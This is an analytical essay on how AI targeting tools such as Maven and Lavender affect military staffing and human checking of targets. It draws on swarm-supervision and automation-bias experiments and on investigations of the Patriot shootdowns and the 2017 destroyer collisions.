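The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. CSIS likewise says the number of targets hit on the first day in Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven.

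The starting figure of under 100 is hard to reconcile with the 2003 attack on Iraq. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) describes the first day in Iran, when the military made 1,000 strikes, as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack. If that compares one day with another, the military hit over 500 targets in a day long before Maven existed. The official may have been counting only targets that staff found during the fighting, while the targets in the opening attack on Iraq came largely from lists prepared in advance. But CENTCOM had a database of prepared targets for Iran as well, so the 1,000 strikes are weak evidence of how fast anybody found or checked a target that day.

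The published rates count different things, and the intervals in this table assume that work continues without a break.

| Rate | What it counts | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour | Targets one officer signed off without Maven | 120 seconds |
| 80 an hour | Targets one officer signed off with Maven | 45 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | The Army's goal, including dismissals | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,000 a day | Strikes on the first day in Iran | 86 seconds |
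| 300 to 500 a day | Strikes in Iran after three weeks | 173 to 288 seconds |
| 5,000 a day | Claimed capacity with language models | 17 seconds |

Al-Monitor, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the pace at 300 to 500 a day, a tenth or less of the capacity the official claimed. By that stage, something other than target processing was probably limiting the campaign, such as the supply of munitions, the number of aircraft or a lack of targets worth hitting.

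If a staff can process 5,000 targets a day and the aircraft can strike only 500, the staff could spend ten times as long on each target without delaying any planned strike. A commander could still need a quick decision about a launcher that is about to drive away, but not about a building that has been on the list for years. Saving money would also be a poor reason to hurry, because the staff are already in place. The public does not know what CENTCOM did with the spare capacity, or whether it had as much as the official's figure implies.

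Two accounts suggest that the speed of targeting has weakened checking. Defense One argues, mainly from the strike on the girls' school in Minab, that staff could not verify targets as fast as they were produced. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson said the process leading up to a commander's decision now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Neither account gives figures for how long people spent on a target before and after Maven. The military could probably measure this, because software that carries a target from one user to the next can record when each of them opened it and passed it on.

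Strike counts can also mislead because they measure activity rather than progress towards winning. ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, made this point when it compared CENTCOM's tally of 6,000 targets after two weeks to the body counts of the Vietnam war. A headquarters that judges itself by that number has a reason to use any time it saves for more strikes.

### Fewer staff or more targets

Most of the evidence suggests that the gain went into more targets. The Pentagon started the programme in 2017 because it had more drone video than people to watch it. Manson describes a case in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot, and some footage went unwatched. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, Maxar's customers would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep up. They were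 never going to hire that many, so software that reviews the images saves no wages.

The number of Maven users has also grown quickly. CSIS estimates that there are now roughly 80,000. It starts from a report of more than 20,000 in May 2025 and doubles that twice over a year, based on Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. The starting figure is uncertain because Whitworth gave it for NGA Maven, which Breaking Defense describes as an imagery tool separate from Palantir's Maven Smart System. But even 40,000 users would be hard to reconcile with a product that mainly removes people from targeting. Many of the users may do other work, and some will open the software once a month.

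Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to reduce the number of staff needed for other military tasks, and they say the military could move those people to other jobs. One of their examples shows how a saving in one office can create work in another. The 18th Airborne Corps can now direct artillery so quickly that its guns would soon run out of ammunition, so supply staff have to plan deliveries faster too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose AI for those staff as well, since it could draw up a delivery plan in minutes. The staff could use the time saved to respond faster or to review the plan more carefully.

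They make a similar proposal for the 72-hour cycle in which the Air Force plans its daily missions. Software could assign aircraft to targets and write the orders, while experienced people would still choose the weapons. They think this would need fewer staff and free the rest to review the results. They also warn that leaders who see the software work well may underestimate the staff and time needed for the remaining judgements, and that staff may skip a check, assuming the system has already done it.

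If a headquarters cut its targeting cell from 60 people to 20 and posted the other 40 elsewhere, the pay bill would stay the same, but the number of people who might question each target would fall by two-thirds.

### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used AI to help it choose targets in Gaza, with a tool called Gospel for buildings and one called Lavender for people. Most of the public claims about Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew the tool was wrong about 10% of the time. They described constant pressure for more targets and said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

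At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At five minutes each, the work would take that person about 3,080 hours, or less than two years. Speed and the demand for volume can explain the short checks, but saving wages cannot, because the extra cost would have been trivial for an army at war. On the podcast with Manson, Bateman, a former Pentagon official, said that AI had let Israel strike more targets than its military could responsibly process, though he did not discuss how Lavender works.

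The Israeli military disputes the investigation. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. That rule does not establish how long the examinations took, and the officers' accounts cannot establish how common the 20-second check was. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how the army drew its sample or whom it counted as a militant.

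Some of what the officers described was a matter of policy rather than software. They said commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, which the military also disputes. If they are right, a longer check on the name would have prevented some mistaken strikes but would not have saved the neighbours of a man Lavender had identified correctly.

### Ukraine's drones

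Ukraine has a different reason to automate, which is that it needs more soldiers. It has fewer people than Russia, and in 2024 it lowered the minimum conscription age for men from 27 to 25 to help fill the gap. Manson estimates that Ukraine and Russia will each make about four million drones this year. Small attack drones usually need a pilot for each flight, and those pilots come from the same pool of people as the infantry. Software that let one crew do the work of two would ease the shortage.

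Jamming gives developers a second motive to automate. When it cuts the radio link, the pilot usually loses the drone, so developers want software that lets the drone follow a target the pilot has already chosen and fly the last stretch on its own. The pilot still makes the initial choice, but if a civilian car pulls up beside the target after the link is lost, the pilot cannot see it or call the drone back, and more time or more colleagues would not help.

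## Experiments on how much one person can supervise

One drone crew can replace two, and one checker can replace four, only if the people who stay can keep up with the work. Some researchers have tested this by giving one person many machines to run. Others have given people advice that was sometimes wrong and counted how often they accepted it. These experiments give some idea of how far a force could cut staff before the remaining people start to miss things, though they don't measure savings.

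### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to deal with the machine.

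Suppose a drone can search a valley alone for 10 minutes and then needs one minute of instructions. After dealing with the first drone, the operator has 10 minutes before it needs attention again. That is enough time for 10 other drones at a minute each, which makes 11 in all:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 10/1 + 1 = 11

In practice, a drone may have to wait for the operator, who then has to work out where it is and what it has seen. If this adds 1.5 minutes to each contact, the contact takes 2.5 minutes and fan-out falls to 10/2.5 + 1, or 5. Switching between tasks can also make people perform worse, because information from one task interferes with the next, according to research cited in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of work on people and robot swarms.

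A force with 110 drones in the air would need 10 operators on duty in the first case and 22 in the second. At $150,000 a post, a budget for 10 operators would be $1.8 million short of the cost of 22 for a single shift. A supplier that timed only the instructions in a demonstration would calculate that 10 were enough.

Better autonomy raises fan-out by lengthening the neglect time. A drone that avoids obstacles, plans its own route and flies home when its battery runs low might need its operator only once an hour. The last column of this table shows what happens if every drone needs three minutes of help at the same time.

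| Time alone | Time per contact | Machines per person | Operators for 110 drones | Wait for the last drone in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 11 | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 | 22 | 12 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 25 | 5 | 72 minutes |

The formula uses average times and assumes that the operator can spread the contacts evenly. On that assumption, an operator with 11 drones is busy every minute. If each drone instead needed a minute of attention at random times, once every 11 minutes on average, two or more would need it in the same minute about a quarter of the time.

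Emergencies are worse because they tend to affect all the drones at once, as when a gust of wind hits, a radio link is jammed or the shared software fails. Better autonomy may prevent some of these emergencies, but it also encourages a force to give each operator more drones, so each drone gets help later when an emergency does happen. The force could keep spare operators for emergencies, but they would appear idle the rest of the time, and an official looking for savings would probably cut them first.

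Forces may also have little experience of operating in difficult conditions. The Defense Science Board noted in 2012 that most American experience with unmanned systems came from places where nobody challenged US control of the air, and it listed jamming among the dangers to prepare for.

The formula also assumes that the machines work separately. When they have to cooperate, the operator's effort can grow faster than their number. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, two robots push on the corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to move it straight. But if the operator can give one order to a whole group, the effort may hardly grow. The 2018 survey describes experiments in which the number of instructions did not change significantly with the size of the swarm.

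### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the largest of these trials under a programme called OFFSET. The programme held six field exercises in mock towns that the US military uses for training. In an earlier project, two people had controlled 50 drones. The goal of OFFSET was for one person to run a swarm of up to 250 air and ground robots across several city blocks.

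Two teams built systems for it. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one user on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured how hard its operators were working. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" to the question in its title and gives the results.

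The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, could not see the town directly and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed it as a model on a table, with symbols for the robots. Nobody steered individual robots. The commander launched a plan that the team had written beforehand and could test in simulation, then added orders such as "Surveil" for a particular building. Software could choose suitable robots nearby and send them. A drone with a low battery could request a replacement and fly back by itself.

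Sensors on each commander recorded speech, the noise level and measures such as heart-rate variability and posture. Software used these to estimate workload every five seconds. A score above 60 counted as overload and one below 25 as underload, because people tend to perform worse when they have too little to do as well as too much. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes.

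Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates showed overload, which at five seconds each is about 32 minutes in 17 hours. Adams says in an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, that the overload came in spikes of three to five minutes, typically in very stressful situations. One came on a day when the wind reached 29 miles an hour, stronger than the team had ever flown in. The commanders told her afterwards that they had never felt unable to continue, and they completed their missions.

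This achievement makes Anduril's claim that one operator might control hundreds of machines more believable, at least for flying and coordinating them. The average of 3.2% is less reassuring, because the overload came when the robots were in trouble. A force that staffed for the average would have nobody spare during those minutes. Workload may also stay high after the cause has passed. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines how operators are affected when the number of robots changes while they are working.

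The workload figures have other weaknesses. They come from only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. A newly trained soldier might find the work much harder. The team had trained its workload software on a different task, a simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. The software also took visual workload from a standard model instead of measuring it, although the commanders did much of their work by looking at a display.

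The number of robots also needs careful interpretation, because the team could mix real and simulated robots in the same mission, and the commander's controls worked identically for both. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) adds that the swarm's composition varied between shifts at the final exercise. Simulated drones are useful for testing whether a person can keep track of them, but they don't need anyone to do physical work such as changing batteries.

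### Who changed the batteries

The ratio of one person to more than 100 robots counts only the commander, not the people who changed the drones' batteries by hand at Fort Campbell. The batteries lasted about 20 minutes, and a mission could run for more than three hours. Keeping 50 drones in the air for three hours would take 450 charged batteries.

The simulated enemy also disabled so many drones that the team added a "mobile medic", a person who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them. For safety, the medic had to wait until a large number of drones had landed. In the interview with Oregon State University, Adams mentions team members covering robots with tarpaulins, pulling them off the field when it rained, and rewriting software on the spot. Other people had planned the missions in advance, so launching one barely changed the commander's workload.

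Some of this help would disappear in a finished product. The Air Force's Predator also seemed to need only a small crew if you ignored the people on the ground, but one continuous patrol needed about 168 people. A fair test of savings would divide the total number of people involved by the number of robots.

OFFSET was meant to give soldiers more robots, not to cut payroll. Taranta and colleagues write that a swarm takes a unit from one machine per soldier to more than 150, and that it may increase effectiveness "by several orders of magnitude". Adams addressed labour costs more directly when discussing civilian uses. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, she says delivery drones make business sense at scale, but will require one person to be responsible for very large numbers of them.

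The trial also made targets unusually easy to recognise. DARPA put printed square codes around the town to stand for enemies, civilians, bombs and intelligence. Each robot looked up what a code meant, so nobody had to decide whether a person beside a lorry was a driver or a soldier.

One order can send 40 robots to search a street, but if they find 12 possible targets, a person who has to approve each strike still has 12 decisions to make. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, can therefore rise to 100 for flying while the number of strikes that person can check properly stays the same. Shield AI plans to demonstrate a swarm of attack drones commanded by one operator. The demonstration would be a better test of this if the company reported how long the operator spent on each target.

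### Aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice about targets in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or an enemy's.

Participants started with five practice rounds without a time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft, which was partly hidden. After answering, most received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. They described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing.

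Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The experiment made right and wrong recommendations equally likely, so the advice should have contradicted the first answer about half the time. If few people changed an answer that matched the advice, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

Participants may have changed their answers because they were guessing, rather than because of automation bias. During practice, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a source that might know better. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

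People with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers on its advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge teaches them its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make checkers trust the software too much.

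People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but this is weak evidence about time pressure. Those rounds appear to have combined a shorter time limit with a more obscured aircraft, and they always came last, so the experiment can't show which of these made people rely more on advice.

The Army's goal for Maven could leave about 14 seconds to check each target, so even 10 seconds is not unusually short for modern targeting.

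### Cadets and civilians

A survey of the public is weak evidence about soldiers, so in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

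| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, only when the advice was wrong, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch although the advice was right, share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The comparison may understate their advantage, because they were better at identifying aircraft and so had more right answers that wrong advice could change. The result is encouraging for human checking of machines, since cadets are the kind of people who will soon be doing it.

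The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The paper's summary table gives a higher overall switching rate, 14%, so the ratio is probably more reliable than the two percentages.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the result. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and how to work with it. The cadets were enthusiastic about its uses but more doubtful than the public that it is more accurate than people. However, nobody assigned some cadets to AI training and others to none, and the cadets differed from the public sample in other ways. They all attended one selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They also took the test three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made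 AI's mistakes more familiar. The analysis adjusts for AI background and practice scores, but scores based on only five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill.

The result is also based on 20 cases in which a cadet accepted wrong advice. The 95% confidence interval for the cadets' adjusted rate is 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The two ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the cadets' true rate could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the estimate.

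The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, and say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easy rounds, with AI advice in four out of nine, would produce about 1,560 rounds of AI advice, and the paper's table lists 1,592. That total therefore seems to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, and someone who was already right had no reason to switch. Some participants probably did reject good advice, but the 45% figure may greatly exaggerate how many.

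### Looking before the machine answers

Participants in both studies had to identify the aircraft before they saw the advice, so they had an answer of their own to defend. An analyst using Maven sees the software's label first. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore an estimate for people who make their own judgment first, and it could be higher for people who start from the machine's answer.

An independent first look takes time that the software is often meant to save. Suppose an analyst needs 60 seconds to identify an object alone and 15 seconds to accept or reject a label. If a force requires analysts to do both for 80 targets an hour, it needs 100 minutes of their time instead of 20. The force would save no labour on that step, though it might catch many more mistakes.

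Independent checks by people may be worth their cost. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective designs for reducing automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The research also found that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simple or too demanding. Adding a paragraph of reasons to a recommendation would be cheaper than hiring another analyst, but it might not improve the check.

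The experiments tested only one kind of mistake, accepting a wrong recommendation. They could not test whether people miss something when the machine gives no warning, as can happen when analysts open only the images the software has flagged.

Questions about an aircraft's wing shape also have clearer right answers than questions about proportionality. A language model can make supervision harder still by giving persuasive reasons for a bad plan, whereas the adviser in these experiments only said friend or enemy. Kahn and her co-authors want similar tests of non-commissioned officers and of mid- and late-career officers, who might respond differently from 22-year-old cadets.

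### Machine plans and human plans

In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, the US Air Force has compared people with machines on a harder task, planning responses to military problems. The Air Force calls these plans "courses of action".

The second experiment took place in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software made recommendations in less than 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. After two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate overall as the people.

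Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software worked about 400 times faster than the human staff, but that not all of its plans would work. He said people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, 2025). The War Zone's headline, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, also refers to false output. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though the Air Force thought one adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

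If 70% of the 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check what the machine had produced in one hour. No staff would do that, because 300 answers to one problem are far more than a commander can use. They would probably ask for the best three. Checking three plans for each of the 20 problems would take one hour at a minute each, or 10 hours at 10 minutes each. The checking time therefore depends on how many plans the staff ask for and how carefully they read them, and hardly at all on the machine's speed.

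The results of the third experiment were better still. One problem was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the people's plans.

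Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. That is better than having a supplier evaluate its own product, and the service has to use whatever it buys. But the Air Force also ran the experiment and wants the programme to succeed, so an outside panel would make the result more convincing, especially if its members did not know which plans came from machines.

The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% figure is for human performance in general. Breaking Defense wrote that "at least one" of the tools made fewer errors than the people did, which is a narrower claim than saying AI plans better than officers. The comparison is still useful to a buyer, who can choose the best tool. But the winner of one trial often does a little worse in the next, because luck helped it win.

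Even with these reservations, a gap of 49 percentage points is large. If it holds up, 52 of every 100 human plans would be bad, compared with three of every 100 machine plans, so a force that insisted on writing every plan by hand would make more mistakes. It could instead let the software write a plan in one minute, have an officer examine it for 10, and still finish eight minutes sooner than the people in the experiment. This is probably the strongest argument for AI in the decision loop, because the force gets faster planning and a longer check from the same staff.

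However, an officer whose own plans fail half the time may struggle to find the three bad ones in 100, although spotting a mistake in a plan is often easier than writing a good one. DASH compared plans, so its published figures don't show how well people correct them.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the output gives commanders options "to execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", meaning several strikes at once. That would be another case of militaries using the time saved to make more decisions. The officers in charge did not present the speed as a way to cut staff. A finance ministry could use the results to argue for smaller planning staffs, but the experiments did not test them.

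### Rare mistakes and long shifts

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their survey, and half of the recommendations they received were wrong. A real checker may work a 12-hour shift with software that is right nearly every time. At 80 targets an hour, the checker would see a wrong target about every 38 minutes if the error rate were 2%, and every two and a half hours if it were 0.5%.

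People may get worse at checking as errors become rarer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The total number of mistakes could still fall if the software improved faster than the checking got worse. But a force can't assume that a reviewer who catches 80% of errors today will still catch 80% next year if there are far fewer to find.

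No lives depended on whether survey participants picked the right aircraft. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or it might frighten them into accepting the first answer they get. The wrong advice in the experiments was also random, whereas an enemy can learn what fools the software and use it repeatedly.

Participants also worked alone, without a superior who wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that the people who write standing procedures can tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. The error then comes from those people, even if the operator has no automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

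### Four checkers or one

None of these experiments tested the change a budget cut would make, which is fewer people checking the same software. OFFSET had one commander throughout, the aircraft studies tested individuals, and DASH compared machines with people.

A force could fairly easily test how many targets one person can check. The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises already bring together the software, soldiers and practice targets. The organisers could prepare 200 target nominations, 20 of them wrong, and give them to cells with four, two or one checkers. If each cell had an hour, four checkers would have 72 seconds of one person's attention for each target, and one checker would have 18 seconds.

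If the single checker missed more errors, the cause could be the lack of time or the lack of colleagues. To find out which, the organisers could give another group of single checkers four hours, so that each target again got 72 seconds. If they caught as many errors as the cells of four did in one hour, the cause was the lack of time, and the force could protect its checks by slowing down. If they still caught fewer, the force would need more people, however much time it had.

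One cell of each kind would be too few, because with only 20 errors to find, a lucky guess or a tired checker could change the result. Ten cells of each kind would give 200 chances to catch an error at each staffing level. The organisers should also include some wrong targets that cannot be identified from the software's data, such as a school that opened after the last satellite pass, so that checkers would have to consult another source or ring somebody who knows the area.

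## Accident investigations where few people watched automated systems

After a fatal accident, investigators can question the crew, read the recorders and find out who trained whom, so their reports contain details that a survey or field trial can't supply. Three cases are relevant to cuts in military staff. US Army Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, and American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. For each case, a buyer of AI would want to know whether saving money was a documented reason for thin staffing, whether a supplier pressed for it, whether the lack of people contributed to the deaths, and whether more people would have helped.

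### A Tornado on its way home

Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British findings are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

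The soldiers in the Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at them. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed in self-defence.

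The computer mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile because its definition covered the many types around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted that definition. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms.

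The British Board of Inquiry named eight contributory factors but did not consider what one more soldier beside the crew could have done. The last column of this table is a judgement on that question.

| Factor | What went wrong | Would one more soldier have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile classification | Definition too broad | No |
| Rules of engagement | Too weak to protect a misidentified friendly aircraft | No |
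| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Only one with different training |
| Battery working on its own | Communications equipment still in transit from the US | Perhaps, by working the radio relay |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | Nobody had loaded one set of codes | Perhaps, by getting the codes |
| Tornado's IFF | A fault its crew did not know about | No |
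| Aircraft routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of Patriot batteries | No |
| Instructions to aircrew | Misleading about flying without IFF | No |

The Board writes that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning separately from its headquarters. The battery could reach its battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. So an extra person might have been most useful at headquarters, with a working data link.

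The American investigation blamed the failure of the Tornado's IFF equipment. CENTCOM concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules but also found fault with the rules themselves.

### An order to get ready

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the second shootdown. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked him to study both incidents.

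Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it (a human in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). After the loss of the Tornado, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired.

Then interference with a radar produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

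The Army added a human check after the first accident, but the second began with an order from the director responsible for that check. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls that recommendation hindsight bias because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

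### Less training for a more automatic machine

In Hawley's view, the Army had created the conditions for both accidents years before. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little friendly traffic to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied aircraft. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, units needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for manual control, and the Army was very pleased with it afterwards.

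Afterwards the Army put less experienced people in Patriot crews and gave them less training. Hawley argues that operators often need more expertise as a machine does more, and thinks the Army had accepted the common myth that they need less. Once the machine handles the ordinary cases, the operator gets less practice but still has to deal with the strange ones, and needs to understand the software well enough to tell when it is wrong. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

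American policy required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley says that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. He writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Counting the people in the loop would not reveal this, because the training cuts don't change the size of the crew.

Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in being proved right. But the British Board criticised the same training, and the Army's own board objected to its emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley also accepts that a crew facing a large missile salvo needs a high level of automation, and that operators who trust the machine too little can be overwhelmed.

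Requiring extra approval can also be dangerous. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky there were no more missiles to shoot at.

Shorter training and less experienced soldiers cost less, so money may have played a part in the cuts. But the British inquiry does not mention cost, and Hawley emphasises complacency after 1991. The closest thing to supplier influence is that the automatic mode was available from Safeguard, which was a reason to include it but not a campaign for cheaper crews. A lack of skill and information contributed to the deaths much more clearly than a lack of people, because another soldier looking at the same symbol for the same minute would probably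 have believed it too.

By 2017 the Army had added false alarms to Patriot training but had not made it much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar errors kept happening in tests of new Patriot software.

### The Fitzgerald and the McCain

The USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain belonged to the main class of destroyer whose crews the Navy had cut under optimal manning. Their collisions in the summer of 2017 killed 17 sailors. The Navy carried out two internal reviews, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on both collisions. The investigations found several causes, and more sailors would have helped with only some of them.

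The evidence is strongest for fatigue. According to GAO, sailors on the bridge of both ships had slept little or not at all the night before. The safety board found that this had made them less aware of what was happening and less able to react. It also found that the Navy had no programme to make sure crews got enough rest. Since 2013 the Navy had only recommended schedules that let sailors sleep at the same time every day.

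Crew shortages could explain some of the fatigue. If a ship has only three people qualified for a round-the-clock watch, each must stand eight hours a day on top of other duties. A fourth would reduce that to six. But a fleet-wide shortage does not prove that a particular sailor missed a night's sleep because of an empty post. The Navy also found that rotating watch schedules cause high levels of fatigue, and it can change a schedule without adding crew.

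In its reviews, the Navy also named inadequate training as a contributing factor. On the McCain, some sailors on watch had recently come from a cruiser with different steering controls and had not been properly trained on the destroyer's.

The McCain's controls were touch screens. Shortly before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles. While making the change, the crew unknowingly moved the steering to the second sailor's station as well. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The crew then slowed one of the two propellers but not the other, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. The captain was right to get the overloaded helmsman help, but the confusion began with the handover. The Navy later decided to return to physical throttles.

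This is the only one of the three cases in which saving money, the purpose of optimal manning, is a documented reason for smaller crews. The Navy had been restoring posts for several years before the collisions, though, and there is no sign that a supplier pressed for the cuts. More sailors would probably have let the crews sleep more, but the crews would still have needed training on the McCain's steering screens.

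### Sleep since the collisions

The Navy introduced a fatigue policy in November 2017. In a GAO survey three years later, an estimated 14% of officers had slept at least seven hours a day on their last deployment, and 67% had slept five hours or less. The estimates come from 143 officers who had stood important watches, and have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

The shortage of enlisted sailors had not eased by November 2023, when about 16% of the posts that ships required were unfilled. For years the Navy had made the gap look smaller by comparing its crews with funded posts instead of required ones. It now reports both comparisons. Planning from required posts raises its forecasts for the next 30 years by 3,000 to 10,000 people.

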